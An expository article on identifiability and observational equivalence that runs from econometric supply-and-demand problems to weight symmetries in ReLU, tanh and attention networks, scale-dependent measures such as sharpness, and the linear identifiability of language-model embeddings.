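# Identifiability and observational equivalence of internal states in learned models

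## What it means for an internal state to be identifiable

In statistics, an unknown quantity is identifiable when perfect knowledge of the observable data would determine its value. Even very small models can contain quantities that are not identifiable. In the model y = abx, for example, an investigator can observe x and y but not the numbers a and b. The model predicts y = 6x when a = 2 and b = 3, when a = 1 and b = 6, and when a = −12 and b = −½, so more measurements of x and y cannot distinguish these settings. Only the product ab, which is 6 in each case, is identifiable.

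Two settings are observationally equivalent when they give the same result under every test in a stated set. In this example, the tests are measurements of y for any chosen x. The equivalence class is the set of all settings that the tests cannot separate, which here is every pair (a, b) whose product is 6. Any member of the class can be turned into any other by multiplying a by some nonzero number c and dividing b by c. The pair (a, b) is therefore identifiable up to a transformation, namely this rescaling. An invariant is a quantity that keeps the same value throughout the class. The product ab is an invariant, and so is the fact that a and b have the same sign, but the sum a + b and the ratio a/b are not.

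P_θ denotes the probability distribution that a model with parameters θ predicts for the data. The parameters are identifiable if P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ = θ′. A weaker version, common in work on neural networks, requires only that P_θ = P_θ′ imply θ ~ θ′, where ~ is some relation stated in advance, such as "equal after reordering the components". The economics dictionary entry *identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008) defines a quantity g(θ) computed from the parameters as identifiable if all observationally equivalent structures give it the same value, so an identifiable quantity is the same thing as an invariant.

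### Supply, demand and the prankster

Economists worked out these definitions on the problem of supply and demand. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, traces the problem to Philip Wright, who pointed out in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, set out the general difficulty. Market records contain a price and a quantity for each period, and each pair is the point where that period's demand and supply lines crossed. Unobserved disturbances shift both lines from one period to the next.

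Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows the true demand and supply equations. The prankster adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and calls the result demand, then adds two fifths of demand to three fifths of supply and calls that supply. If a one-unit rise in price lowers true demand by one unit and raises true supply by one unit, it lowers the fake demand by a third of a unit and raises the fake supply by a fifth, so both fake equations slope the right way. Every observation that satisfies the true pair of equations also satisfies the fake pair, so no amount of market data can show that the fake pair is wrong.

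An assumption about which variables enter which equation can distinguish a true equation from a mixture. Suppose rainfall affects the supply of a crop but not the demand for it. Any mixture of the two equations then contains rainfall, which the model excludes from demand, so demand is identifiable. Supply is still not identifiable, because a mixture that contains rainfall has a form the model allows for supply. If rainfall in fact had no effect on supply, demand would not be identifiable either. Koopmans gives another case, in which demand depends on this year's income and last year's, and supply contains no variable that is absent from demand. The price slope of demand is then undetermined, but the ratio between the two income effects is the same in every mixture that contains some of the true demand equation. The ratio is therefore identifiable, as the product ab is in y = abx.

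Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, showed how to check local identifiability by calculation, using the information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predicted distribution is to small changes in the parameters. Under weak regularity conditions, parameters are locally identifiable exactly when this matrix is nonsingular, meaning that no small step in any direction leaves the predictions unchanged to first order. For y = abx with added random noise, the matrix at a = 2, b = 3 has rows (9, 6) and (6, 4), apart from a common factor, so its determinant is 9 × 4 − 6 × 6 = 0. Raising a by one per cent and lowering b by one per cent, a step in the direction (2, −3), leaves the predictions unchanged to first order.

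Rothenberg's check tests only whether a parameter is locally identifiable. In the model y = a²x, a = 2 passes because no other value near 2 gives the same predictions. The parameter is still ambiguous because a = −2 gives identical predictions.

Engineers took up the question at about the same time. *On Structural Identifiability* (1970) examined how much measurements of a system's inputs and outputs reveal about its internal structure, and which experiments would determine the internal couplings uniquely. Researchers now ask similar questions about neural networks.

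### What more data would and would not cure

Partial identification is the middle case between a quantity that the data fix and one that they leave entirely open. Suppose someone knows on other grounds that b lies between 1 and 3. Since ab = 6, a must then lie between 2 and 6. More data will not narrow this interval, but it is still useful. Lewbel calls the set of values observationally equivalent to the true one the identified set, and counts a parameter as partially identified if that set excludes any value. This standard is generous. Even with no outside knowledge about b, a counts as partially identified because the data rule out a = 0, though they rule out nothing else. Stating the set is usually more informative than stating that the parameter is partially identified.

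Estimation error is a different problem from non-identifiability. If the measurements are noisy, ten readings might put ab at 5.7 and another ten at 6.4. More readings will bring the estimate of ab closer to 6, but no number of readings will bring an estimate of a closer to 2. Koopmans separated the two problems by asking what would remain undetermined even with unlimited observations.

In research on neural networks, statistical error is easy to confuse with non-identifiability because both show up as findings that fail to replicate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "responsive" brain regions with the standard analysis of the day. The regions appeared because the analysis ran very many statistical tests without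 correcting for their number. The 2025 paper reproduces the effect in BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's internal values correlated with the sentiment of the sentence at a nominally significant level. A standard correction removes that result, but neither the correction nor more precise estimates would resolve what the paper treats as the deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well.

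Identifiability is always relative to an assumed model, so a unique answer can still be wrong. For example, if rain keeps shoppers at home, assuming that rain doesn't affect demand yields a single but false demand curve. Hendry, Lu and Mizon (2001), in *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure*, distinguish uniqueness from correspondence to reality and from interpretability. They point out that a correctly identified model may not match the underlying structure, or that people may misinterpret it.

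### Neural networks and three kinds of access

A neural network is a function made of layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of adjustable numbers called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The vector a layer produces for a given input is its activation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this as a chain in which a⁽⁰⁾ is the input x, each later a⁽ˡ⁾ is a function of a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, and the last one is the output y. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data. A feature is a direction or subspace of the activations that an analyst treats as one unit of meaning, and whether that treatment is justified is an empirical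 question. The model y = abx is a two-layer network without the nonlinear step, where the first layer computes h = bx and the second computes y = ah.

Equivalence depends on which tests the investigator may run. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but testing them with a magnet does. With a network, an investigator may be able to see outputs, read activations, or change activations and watch the effect. People who audit AI systems distinguish similar but not identical levels of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "black-box" for access to inputs and outputs only, "grey-box" for a limited view of the inner workings, such as activations, and "white-box" for full access, including the weights and the ability to train the model further.

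In the tiny network, the outputs alone determine only the product ab. If an observer can also read the activation h, a single example narrows the equivalence class to one pair (a, b). For instance, if x = 1 gives h = 3 and y = 6, then b = 3 and a = 2.

Recording a network's activations and outputs is not always enough to identify which internal states it uses. Suppose a network has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, that both equal 3x, and its output is y = 2h₁. Without seeing the weights, an observer who records activations and outputs cannot distinguish this network from one that computes 2h₂ or h₁ + h₂, because the two units agree on every input. If h₁ is then set to zero and h₂ is left unchanged, the output drops to zero in the first network, stays the same in the second, and halves in the third.

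That experiment separates information that is merely present in a network from information that the network uses. Researchers usually look for the former with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that probes can reveal correlated structure without establishing a mechanism, and considers the problem especially pressing for latent reasoning models, which carry out intermediate steps in their activations instead of in written text. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a layer whose activations accurately predict whether a language model will refuse a request. The layer may contribute to the refusal, or earlier layers may encode some other concept that influences both the layer's activations and the refusal. The probe would be equally accurate in either case.

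### Why reading every weight does not settle the matter

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the most common interpretability tasks are not identifiable, while granting that a network's weights and activations are fully accessible. An economist has to infer the slope of demand, but anyone with a network's weights file can look up a = 2 and b = 3, record every activation on any input, and make any changes they like.

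Researchers who already have a network's weights still have to infer an explanation of it, which the paper defines as a simpler model that correctly answers some range of questions about the network. To define this task, they choose the questions, the class of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if a single explanation has the lowest expected error, ignoring differences due to symmetries that the researcher has decided don't matter. Under this definition, identifiability depends on both the network and the task, so the same network can have a single best explanation for one task and several for another.

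An invented example shows how this can happen even when nothing is hidden. Let x be positive, let h₁ and h₂ both equal 6x, and let the output be the larger of the two. Suppose we want to find the circuit, the part of the computational graph that multiplies by six. If we delete either unit by setting it to zero, the output is still 6x, so each unit on its own is a working circuit. Neither is simpler than the other, and no other number in the file favours either one. The identifiable claim is that either unit suffices. Large networks also contain this kind of redundancy. The paper calls it overdetermination and cites experiments in which researchers disabled a component and saw no change in behaviour because other pathways compensated.

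Adding tests can shrink an equivalence class of explanations, because a new test may separate explanations that agreed on all the earlier ones, and those already separated stay separated. Narrowing the class of admissible explanations can also shrink it, by excluding rivals before anyone runs a test, as the rainfall assumption did. The answer is then only as good as the exclusion, for networks as for markets.

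Questions about meaning are harder to answer than questions about circuits. The file shows that h = 3x, but not whether h is the number of feet in x yards or the number of legs on x three-legged stools. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, note that mechanistic interpretability has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They instead ask whether two models share an interpretation, which one can try to establish without stating it. They count two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent.

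Even when every weight in a network is known, two questions remain open. The first is which distinctions between its features, circuits, algorithms or beliefs are invariant, given the permitted tests and, as Joshi and colleagues insist, the stated assumptions. The second is whether states that no permitted test can separate are really one state under several descriptions, as Leibniz's principle of the identity of indiscernibles might suggest. The settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) make the second question awkward, because anyone who can read h can tell them apart, even though they are equivalent to an observer who sees only y.

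## Weights that a network's outputs cannot tell apart

The settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) give the same outputs in a network with no nonlinear step. Adding a nonlinear step removes some of this freedom to change the weights, but not all of it. One common choice is the ReLU, relu(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

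y = 2·relu(3x) + 4·relu(1 − x)

At x = 2 the first unit contributes 12 and the second contributes nothing, so y = 12. At x = ½ they contribute 3 and 2, so y = 5. Listing the units in the opposite order changes the weights file but not the sum, so someone who sees only inputs and outputs can't detect the change. Nor can they detect a rescaling, which multiplies a unit's incoming weight and constant term (the bias) by a positive number c and divides its outgoing weight by c. With c = ⅓, the first term becomes 6·relu(x), which equals 2·relu(3x) for every x. The number c must be positive because c = −1, for example, would give −2·relu(−3x), which is 0 at x = 2 instead of 12.

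The graph of this function bends at x = 0, where the slope rises by 6, and at x = 1, where it rises by 4. These two positions and two slope changes are the same for all weights and biases that produce the function. The network's six weights and biases therefore give it only four degrees of freedom. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) uses the difference between these counts, which is two here, as a measure of redundancy.

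### Sussmann's theorem

Hector Sussmann proved in 1992 that the equivalence class is much smaller for networks with one hidden layer whose nonlinear function is tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged. For example, 2·tanh(3x) = −2·tanh(−3x). Rescaling the weights changes the output, since at x = 1, 2·tanh(3x) is about 1.99 and 6·tanh(x) is about 4.57.

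As stated in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023), the theorem is that two irreducible settings of the weights compute the same function if and only if exchanging hidden units and flipping their signs turns one into the other. A setting is irreducible when no hidden unit is superfluous, which requires that every unit have a nonzero outgoing weight and at least one nonzero incoming weight, and that no two units have incoming weights and biases that are identical or differ only by an overall sign. An irreducible setting with n hidden units is one of exactly 2ⁿ × n! equivalent settings, or 48 for three units. The absolute values of the weights are therefore identifiable up to the order of the units.

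Irreducibility is a condition on the weights, which the investigator cannot see. Weights chosen at random almost always satisfy it, but training does not choose weights at random, so trained weights may not.

*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) proves a similar result for tanh networks with more layers, under stricter conditions. The biases in a layer must be nonzero and have different absolute values, and the ratio of two weights leaving the same unit must not be a fraction with a small denominator. The paper describes these conditions as more than adequate and suggests looking for minimal ones. *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2019) addresses the same question for other S-shaped functions.

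### Duplicate, dead and hidden units

Reducible networks have larger equivalence classes. If two tanh units have the same incoming weights and bias, the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, so 2 and 4 could equally be 1 and 5 or −10 and 16. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values at all. The same happens in ReLU networks, which also allow a less obvious coincidence:

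6·relu(x) + 6·relu(1 − x) = 6·relu(−x) + 6·relu(x − 1) + 6

Both sides equal 12 at x = 2 and 6 at x = ½, yet no reordering or positive rescaling turns one into the other. The two sides match only because the two slope changes are exactly equal. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, generic weights (those without such coincidences) are identifiable up to reordering and rescaling.

Deeper ReLU networks can have different weights but identical outputs, even without any coincidence among the weights. For example, relu(relu(x + s) − 1 − s) equals relu(x − 1) for every x and any s greater than −1. The inner unit bends at x = −s, but the outer unit is switched off there, so the bend never reaches the output. An investigator who sees only outputs cannot locate the bend, and small changes to the other weights do not remove the ambiguity.

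Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar study hidden bends of this kind in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026). For three-layer networks with a bottleneck and generic weights, they describe the whole equivalence class and give an efficient algorithm for deciding whether two settings of the weights compute the same function. They also construct networks that are not identifiable even though every pair of consecutive layers is, so checking a network two layers at a time cannot establish that its weights are identifiable.

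Under certain conditions, the weights of a deep ReLU network can be identified from its outputs. Phuong and Lampert showed in 2020 that every architecture whose layers never widen has at least one setting of the weights that is identifiable up to reordering and rescaling. Rolnick and Kording, in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), recover weights from the geometry of the boundaries at which units switch on and off. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) proves that if two networks with the same layer widths meet a set of geometric conditions and agree on a given region of inputs, their weights agree up to reordering and positive rescaling. Gegenfurtner and colleagues point out that the existence of identifiable settings does not make generic settings identifiable, and that redundancy varies across the space of weights.

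### Attention layers

Language models use transformers, whose distinctive component is the attention head. A head multiplies the vector at each position in the text by a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, then compares queries with keys to determine how much each position draws on the others. These comparisons depend on the two matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves them unchanged for any invertible matrix M. In a head of width 64, M has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries that can vary freely as long as M stays invertible. The value and output matrices, which carry information out of the head, allow another 4,096.

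*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) states conditions under which these changes, together with reordering the heads, are the only ambiguity in one attention layer. The matrices must have full rank, and no two heads may have the same query–key product. The paper also proves the corresponding result for rotary position encoding, which many current models use to represent word order. This encoding rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. Because these rotations come between W_Q and W_K, most invertible matrices no longer cancel. Those that still cancel can only rotate and rescale 32 separate planes, which reduces the 4,096 free numbers to 64. The value–output ambiguity is unaffected.

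Adding attention heads also reduces the share of query and key weights that cannot be identified. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculates that for heads of the usual size, without rotary encoding, this share falls from a half with one head to 1/(2H) with H heads, or one twenty-fourth with twelve heads. Multiple heads and rotary encoding both improve identifiability, but designers introduced them for other reasons.

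These results concern a single layer. Tran and colleagues know of no complete account of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model, and *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) lists identifiability for deep networks with nonlinear attention as an open problem. Nobody can yet state the full equivalence class of a working language model's weights, even with access to every possible output.

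### Sharpness, gradients and other quantities that depend on scale

A claim about a network's weights is a claim about its function only if it holds for every set of weights that computes that function. Sharpness is the best-known quantity that can differ between such sets of weights. Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss, which measures error on the training data. A minimum is sharp if the loss rises steeply as the weights move away from it, and flat if the loss rises slowly. Many researchers have suspected that flat minima generalise better, meaning they predict better on new data.

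The problem appears in the one-unit network y = a·relu(wx). Suppose the training data are a single example, x = 1 and y = 6, and the loss is half the squared error. Every positive pair with aw = 6 fits the example perfectly, and the loss's maximum curvature at that pair is a² + w². This is 13 for 2·relu(3x), 37 for 6·relu(x), and about 3,600 for 60·relu(0.1x). All three are the same function, so they do equally well on new data despite their different curvatures.

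Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that, for networks with one hidden ReLU layer, rescaling the weights without changing the network's outputs can make the curvature at any minimum arbitrarily large, unless the curvature is zero in every direction. Naive sharpness therefore depends on which weights are used to represent the function. Another definition measures flatness by the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays nearly constant. That volume is infinite at every minimum with nonzero weight matrices, because the rescaling can continue without limit, so all such minima count as equally flat.

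Flatness may still be relevant. Training usually starts from small random weights and may reach only a small part of each equivalence class, so raw sharpness could correlate with generalisation among networks trained in the same way. A measure of flatness that rescaling can't change is safer. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) treats equivalent weight settings as a single point before measuring flatness, and proves links between the resulting measure and generalisation. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another measure that is invariant to rescaling, and notes that invariant measures still differ in how well they track generalisation.

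Rescaling a network's weights can change which parts appear to matter, even when its outputs stay the same. To make a model smaller, engineers sometimes rank attention heads by the size of their gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes with each weight, and remove the lowest-ranked heads. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied query matrices by a constant and divided key matrices by the same constant, checked that predictions had not changed, and computed the rankings again. Across 66 tests on text classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was one in three. In one sentiment classifier, Kim removed 22 heads according to each ranking, and four of the 22 differed. One of the resulting models was 94.84 per cent accurate and the other 50.92 per cent, close to guessing.

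That gap comes from the largest of 14 such tests, and Kim chose the rescalings. In the eight public models Kim examined, balancing the paired matrices required factors only between 0.837 and 1.077, so ordinary models are not far out of balance. But rankings changed even under the mildest rescalings tested, and Kim proves that a suitable rescaling can produce any ranking if the relevant gradients are nonzero. In every test, decisions were the same before and after rescaling when Kim either balanced each pair before measuring or removed a head and observed the effect on the outputs.

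Rescaled networks that compute the same function can produce different outputs after further training. Suppose 2·relu(3x) and 6·relu(x) each take one gradient step of size 0.01 on a new example, x = 1 and y = 7. The first network's output at x = 1 rises from 6 to about 6.13, and the second's to about 6.37. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) claims that no standard training algorithm treats equivalent transformer weights alike.

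Rounding can also separate weights that produce the same outputs. If an engineer rounds weights to whole numbers to save memory, 2·relu(3x) is unchanged, but the equivalent 20·relu(0.3x) becomes 20·relu(0), which is zero everywhere. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses this by searching among equivalent transformer weights for versions that lose less when rounded.

Matching losses are weaker evidence than matching outputs. In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) distinguish parameter changes that preserve the function from those that preserve only the loss. For example, predictions one unit too high and one unit too low have the same squared error, but they are different outputs.

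### The last layer of a production model

Outputs can reveal some internal facts about a commercial language model whose weights are secret. The model's last layer multiplies a hidden vector of width h by a matrix W to produce one score, called a logit, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The model then converts the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary usually has many more than h tokens.

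In a model with four tokens and h = 2, the rows of W might be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). A hidden vector (s, t) then gives the logits s, t, s + t and 2s − t. The first two logits determine the other two, so all possible outputs lie in a two-dimensional plane, even though each is a list of four numbers. In general, the logits lie in a subspace of dimension at most h, and the dimension is exactly h if W has full rank and the hidden vectors vary in every direction.

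Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this fact to OpenAI models with the company's permission. They found hidden widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo but withheld those figures at OpenAI's request. OpenAI confirmed all five widths.

The dimension of the outputs measures the width a model uses, which can differ from the width in its design. GPT-2 Small, an openly available model, has a hidden width of 768, but Carlini and colleagues measured 757 and found that the model effectively uses only that many dimensions. An owner could also pad the last layer to make a model appear wider than it is.

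For ada and babbage, Carlini and colleagues also recovered all of W up to an unknown invertible h × h matrix G. The outputs cannot determine G, because replacing W with WG and each hidden vector v with G⁻¹v leaves every logit unchanged. In the four-token example, doubling the first column of W and halving s doesn't change the outputs. The third row of W is still the sum of the first two, because multiplying W by G preserves linear relations between rows. But the angle between the first and third rows falls from 45 to about 27 degrees. The same linear ambiguity arises when researchers compare the embeddings of two language models.

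Knowing more about the architecture shrinks the class. Under some formal assumptions about the transformer, G must be orthogonal (a rotation or reflection), which leaves about h²/2 unknown numbers instead of h². Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths and angles, so those become identifiable too. Carlini and colleagues proved that this reduction is possible but had no efficient way to compute it. They also saw no obvious way to extend their result beyond the last layer, because the layers before it are nonlinear.

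OpenAI and Google changed their public interfaces in response, to block this kind of recovery or make it more expensive. The mathematical limits also depend on how computers do arithmetic. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so that number is unidentifiable in exact arithmetic. However, *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that rounding can reveal it.

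## Embeddings of two language models with the same predictions

Carlini and colleagues could recover the last layer of a commercial model only up to an unknown invertible matrix. The same ambiguity arises when researchers compare two language models that assign identical next-token probabilities in every possible context. The question is how much the vectors used to compute those probabilities can differ.

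Let x be a context, meaning the text so far, and let y be a token that might come next. The hidden vector that enters the last layer is the embedding f(x), and the last layer's row of weights for token y is the unembedding g(y). Both have d coordinates. The token's score, or logit, is the dot product f(x)·g(y), and its probability is as follows, where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

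Choose any invertible d × d matrix M, and replace each f(x) with Mf(x) and each g(y) with (M⁻¹)ᵀg(y). The new score is

(Mf(x))·((M⁻¹)ᵀg(y)) = f(x)ᵀMᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀg(y) = f(x)·g(y)

because Mᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀ is the identity matrix. No score changes, so no probability changes. Adding one fixed vector to every unembedding doesn't affect the predictions either, since it only adds the same number to every score in a given context. The predictions therefore depend on the unembeddings only through the differences between them.

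### Cosine similarity

Suppose two contexts have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, is 0. Let M = diag(3, 1), which triples the first coordinate. The embeddings become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with dot product 8 and lengths √10, so their cosine similarity is 0.8. Dividing the first coordinate of every unembedding by 3 keeps all the scores the same. For example, a token with unembedding (6, 2) now has (2, 2), and its scores in the two contexts are still 8 and 4. Multiplying by c instead of 3 gives a cosine similarity of (c² − 1)/(c² + 1), which can take any value between −1 and 1. The predictions therefore don't determine the cosine similarity of these two embeddings.

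Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found the same problem in matrix factorisation. Recommender systems use this method to give each user and each item a vector and predict their interactions from dot products. Engineers often use the cosine between two item vectors to measure how alike the items are. Whether that cosine is unique depends on the penalty that training places on large values. If the penalty applies only to the products of user and item vectors, any rescaling of the coordinates fits equally well. In an extreme case with as many dimensions as items, one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between every pair of different items zero.

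If the penalty applies to the user vectors and item vectors separately, the solution is unique up to rotation, and since rotations preserve cosines, the cosines are unique. In the model y = abx, a penalty on a² + b² would similarly select a = b = √6 or a = b = −√6 from the pairs with ab = 6. A unique cosine may still be a poor measure of similarity in meaning, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether this one is a good measure. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, and found that reasonable rescalings of a single trained model gave very different item similarities. Their analysis covers only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems.

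Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem is training without normalisation. Requiring unit length during training restricts which vectors the model can learn, whereas scaling vectors to unit length afterwards cannot help because the cosine already divides by length. Bouhsine claims that the training requirement rules out every rescaling as long as the item vectors span the space. The example above is an exception. The vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 have unit length, as do (3, 1)/√10 and (3, −1)/√10, and a rescaling of the coordinates turns one pair into the other. A third item at (1, 0) would exclude that rescaling, which would change the item's length. With enough items in varied directions, only rotations and reflections remain, so requiring unit length during training works for most realistic catalogues.

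### When equal predictions force a linear relation

Multiplying by M preserves the predictions. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models give the same probabilities and a diversity condition holds, then an invertible linear transformation turns one model's embeddings into the other's.

The proof is short, and a case with d = 2 and the tokens "yes", "no" and "maybe" contains the idea. Subtracting log-probabilities cancels the denominators:

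log p(yes | x) − log p(maybe | x) = f(x)·(g(yes) − g(maybe))

The same holds for "no" and "maybe". If the two difference vectors are (2, 0) and (1, 1), and f(x) = (f₁, f₂), then the two log-odds are 2f₁ and f₁ + f₂, which together determine f₁ and f₂. A second model with the same predictions has the same log-odds. Its difference vectors may be different, but as long as neither is a multiple of the other, its embedding can also be solved for from these log-odds. Each embedding is therefore an invertible linear function of the two log-odds, and so of the other embedding.

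With d dimensions, the argument uses d pairs of tokens, whose difference vectors form the columns of a matrix L for one model and L′ for the other. The diversity condition is that some choice of pairs makes both matrices invertible, which requires at least d + 1 tokens. Equal predictions then give Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x). GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, has more than enough tokens, but an image classifier with ten classes and a 64-dimensional embedding cannot meet the condition. Later versions of the theorem also require the embeddings to span all d dimensions. Because the theorem is about the functions f and g rather than the weights that compute them, the two networks can have different architectures, and the weight symmetries of the previous section don't matter.

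Roeder and colleagues then tested how close ordinary training comes to this result. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the directions in each model along which the two sets of embeddings correlate most strongly. The mean correlation is 1 if each set is an invertible linear function of the other, and 0 if they have no linear relation. In a simulated task with 18 classes and two-dimensional embeddings, built to satisfy every assumption, two networks with different random starts learned embeddings that were almost perfectly linearly related. In models trained to match the top and bottom patches of small photographs, linear similarity rose over the course of training. It was also higher with more training data and with wider hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units.

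They also compared four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The embeddings in the last layer were much more strongly correlated across the four models than the activations in three earlier layers. The theorem doesn't cover this comparison, because the four models differ in width and don't make identical predictions.

### Models with different numbers of dimensions

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) dropped the diversity condition and the requirement that the two models have the same number of dimensions, which makes the equivalence class larger. For example, we can add a third coordinate to a model's two-dimensional embeddings, equal to the number of words in the context, and add a third coordinate of zero to every unembedding. All the scores stay the same, but the word count need not be a linear function of the first two coordinates, so there may be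 no linear map from the old embeddings to the new ones.

In each model in this example, only two dimensions affect the predictions. Marconato and colleagues call this number the effective complexity. To compute it, one projects the space that the unembedding differences span onto the space that the embeddings span, and counts the dimensions of the result. Effective complexity is an invariant, because models with the same predictions always share it, whatever their d. Carlini and colleagues measured 757 dimensions in GPT-2 Small, which is roughly an estimate of its effective complexity. If that estimate is right, the model narrowly fails the diversity condition despite its large vocabulary.

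Two models are extended-linearly equivalent if they have the same effective complexity and, after each is projected onto the dimensions that affect its predictions, one invertible linear map relates their embeddings and another relates their unembedding differences. Together, the two maps must preserve every dot product between embeddings and unembedding differences. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models give the same probabilities in every context if and only if they are extended-linearly equivalent. When the models have equal dimensions and satisfy the diversity condition, this reduces to the result of Roeder and colleagues.

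*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) applies the idea of an ignored coordinate to supervised models in general. Adding unused information to a model's representation leaves its predictions unchanged but alters how compressed the representation is and whether it has discarded irrelevant details. Input–output behaviour therefore does not identify these properties. In the example above, a probe could recover the word count perfectly, although no prediction depends on it.

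### Which linear properties every equivalent model shares

Researchers have repeatedly found linear structure in language models. For example, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often roughly parallel to the difference between the vectors for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues asked whether a pattern like this in one model must also appear in every other model that makes the same predictions.

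One of the properties they studied is relational linearity. Let s be a text and q a question about it, such as "Is the text written in English?", and write sq for the text followed by the question. A model represents q linearly if a fixed matrix A and a fixed vector a give

f(sq) = Af(s) + a

for every text s. The embedding of the text alone then already contains, in linear form, what the model needs to answer the question. Now take an equivalent model whose embeddings are f′(x) = Mf(x). Substituting gives

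f′(sq) = (MAM⁻¹)f′(s) + Ma

so this model also represents q linearly, with a different matrix and vector. The same argument runs in reverse, so either all the equivalent models have the property or none do. The theorem in *All or None* extends this to models that fail the diversity condition, where the linear relation need only hold on a chosen subspace. Its conclusion then requires that the relation involve only those parts of the embeddings and unembeddings that affect predictions.

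It follows that if a model represents the question linearly, a linear probe on f(s) can reproduce the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give after reading the question. All equivalent models have such a probe, though its weights differ between models.

Parallel differences between unembeddings correspond to a pattern in the predictions. The two differences in the "easy" and "lucky" example are parallel exactly when some nonzero constant β satisfies

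log [p(easy | x)/p(easiest | x)] = β log [p(lucky | x)/p(luckiest | x)]

in every context x. Models with the same predictions agree on whether this equation holds, so they agree on whether the differences are parallel. Without diversity, they need agree only within the subspace that affects predictions. Outside it, the vectors can point anywhere.

This makes it surprising that parallel differences show up so clearly in practice. Researchers often find them by plotting the directions in which the vectors vary most. Large distortions in the ignored dimensions would dominate such a plot and hide the pattern, but this evidently doesn't happen. Marconato and colleagues infer that trained models occupy only part of their equivalence class, perhaps because designers choose a d for which diversity holds, or because training favours certain solutions. Their theorem does not explain why linear properties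 arise, and it assumes that the models share a vocabulary and make exactly the same predictions.

### Predictions that are close but not equal

Separately trained models almost never make exactly the same predictions. The usual measure of their difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages log(p/p′) over tokens, weighting each token by its probability p under one of the models, so unlikely tokens add almost nothing to it. Suppose one model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.999998999, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, and another swaps the last two. The KL divergence is about 0.000007, but the log-odds between the two unlikely tokens change from 6.9 to −6.9. Embeddings are linear functions of log-odds, so they can differ greatly even when the KL divergence is tiny.

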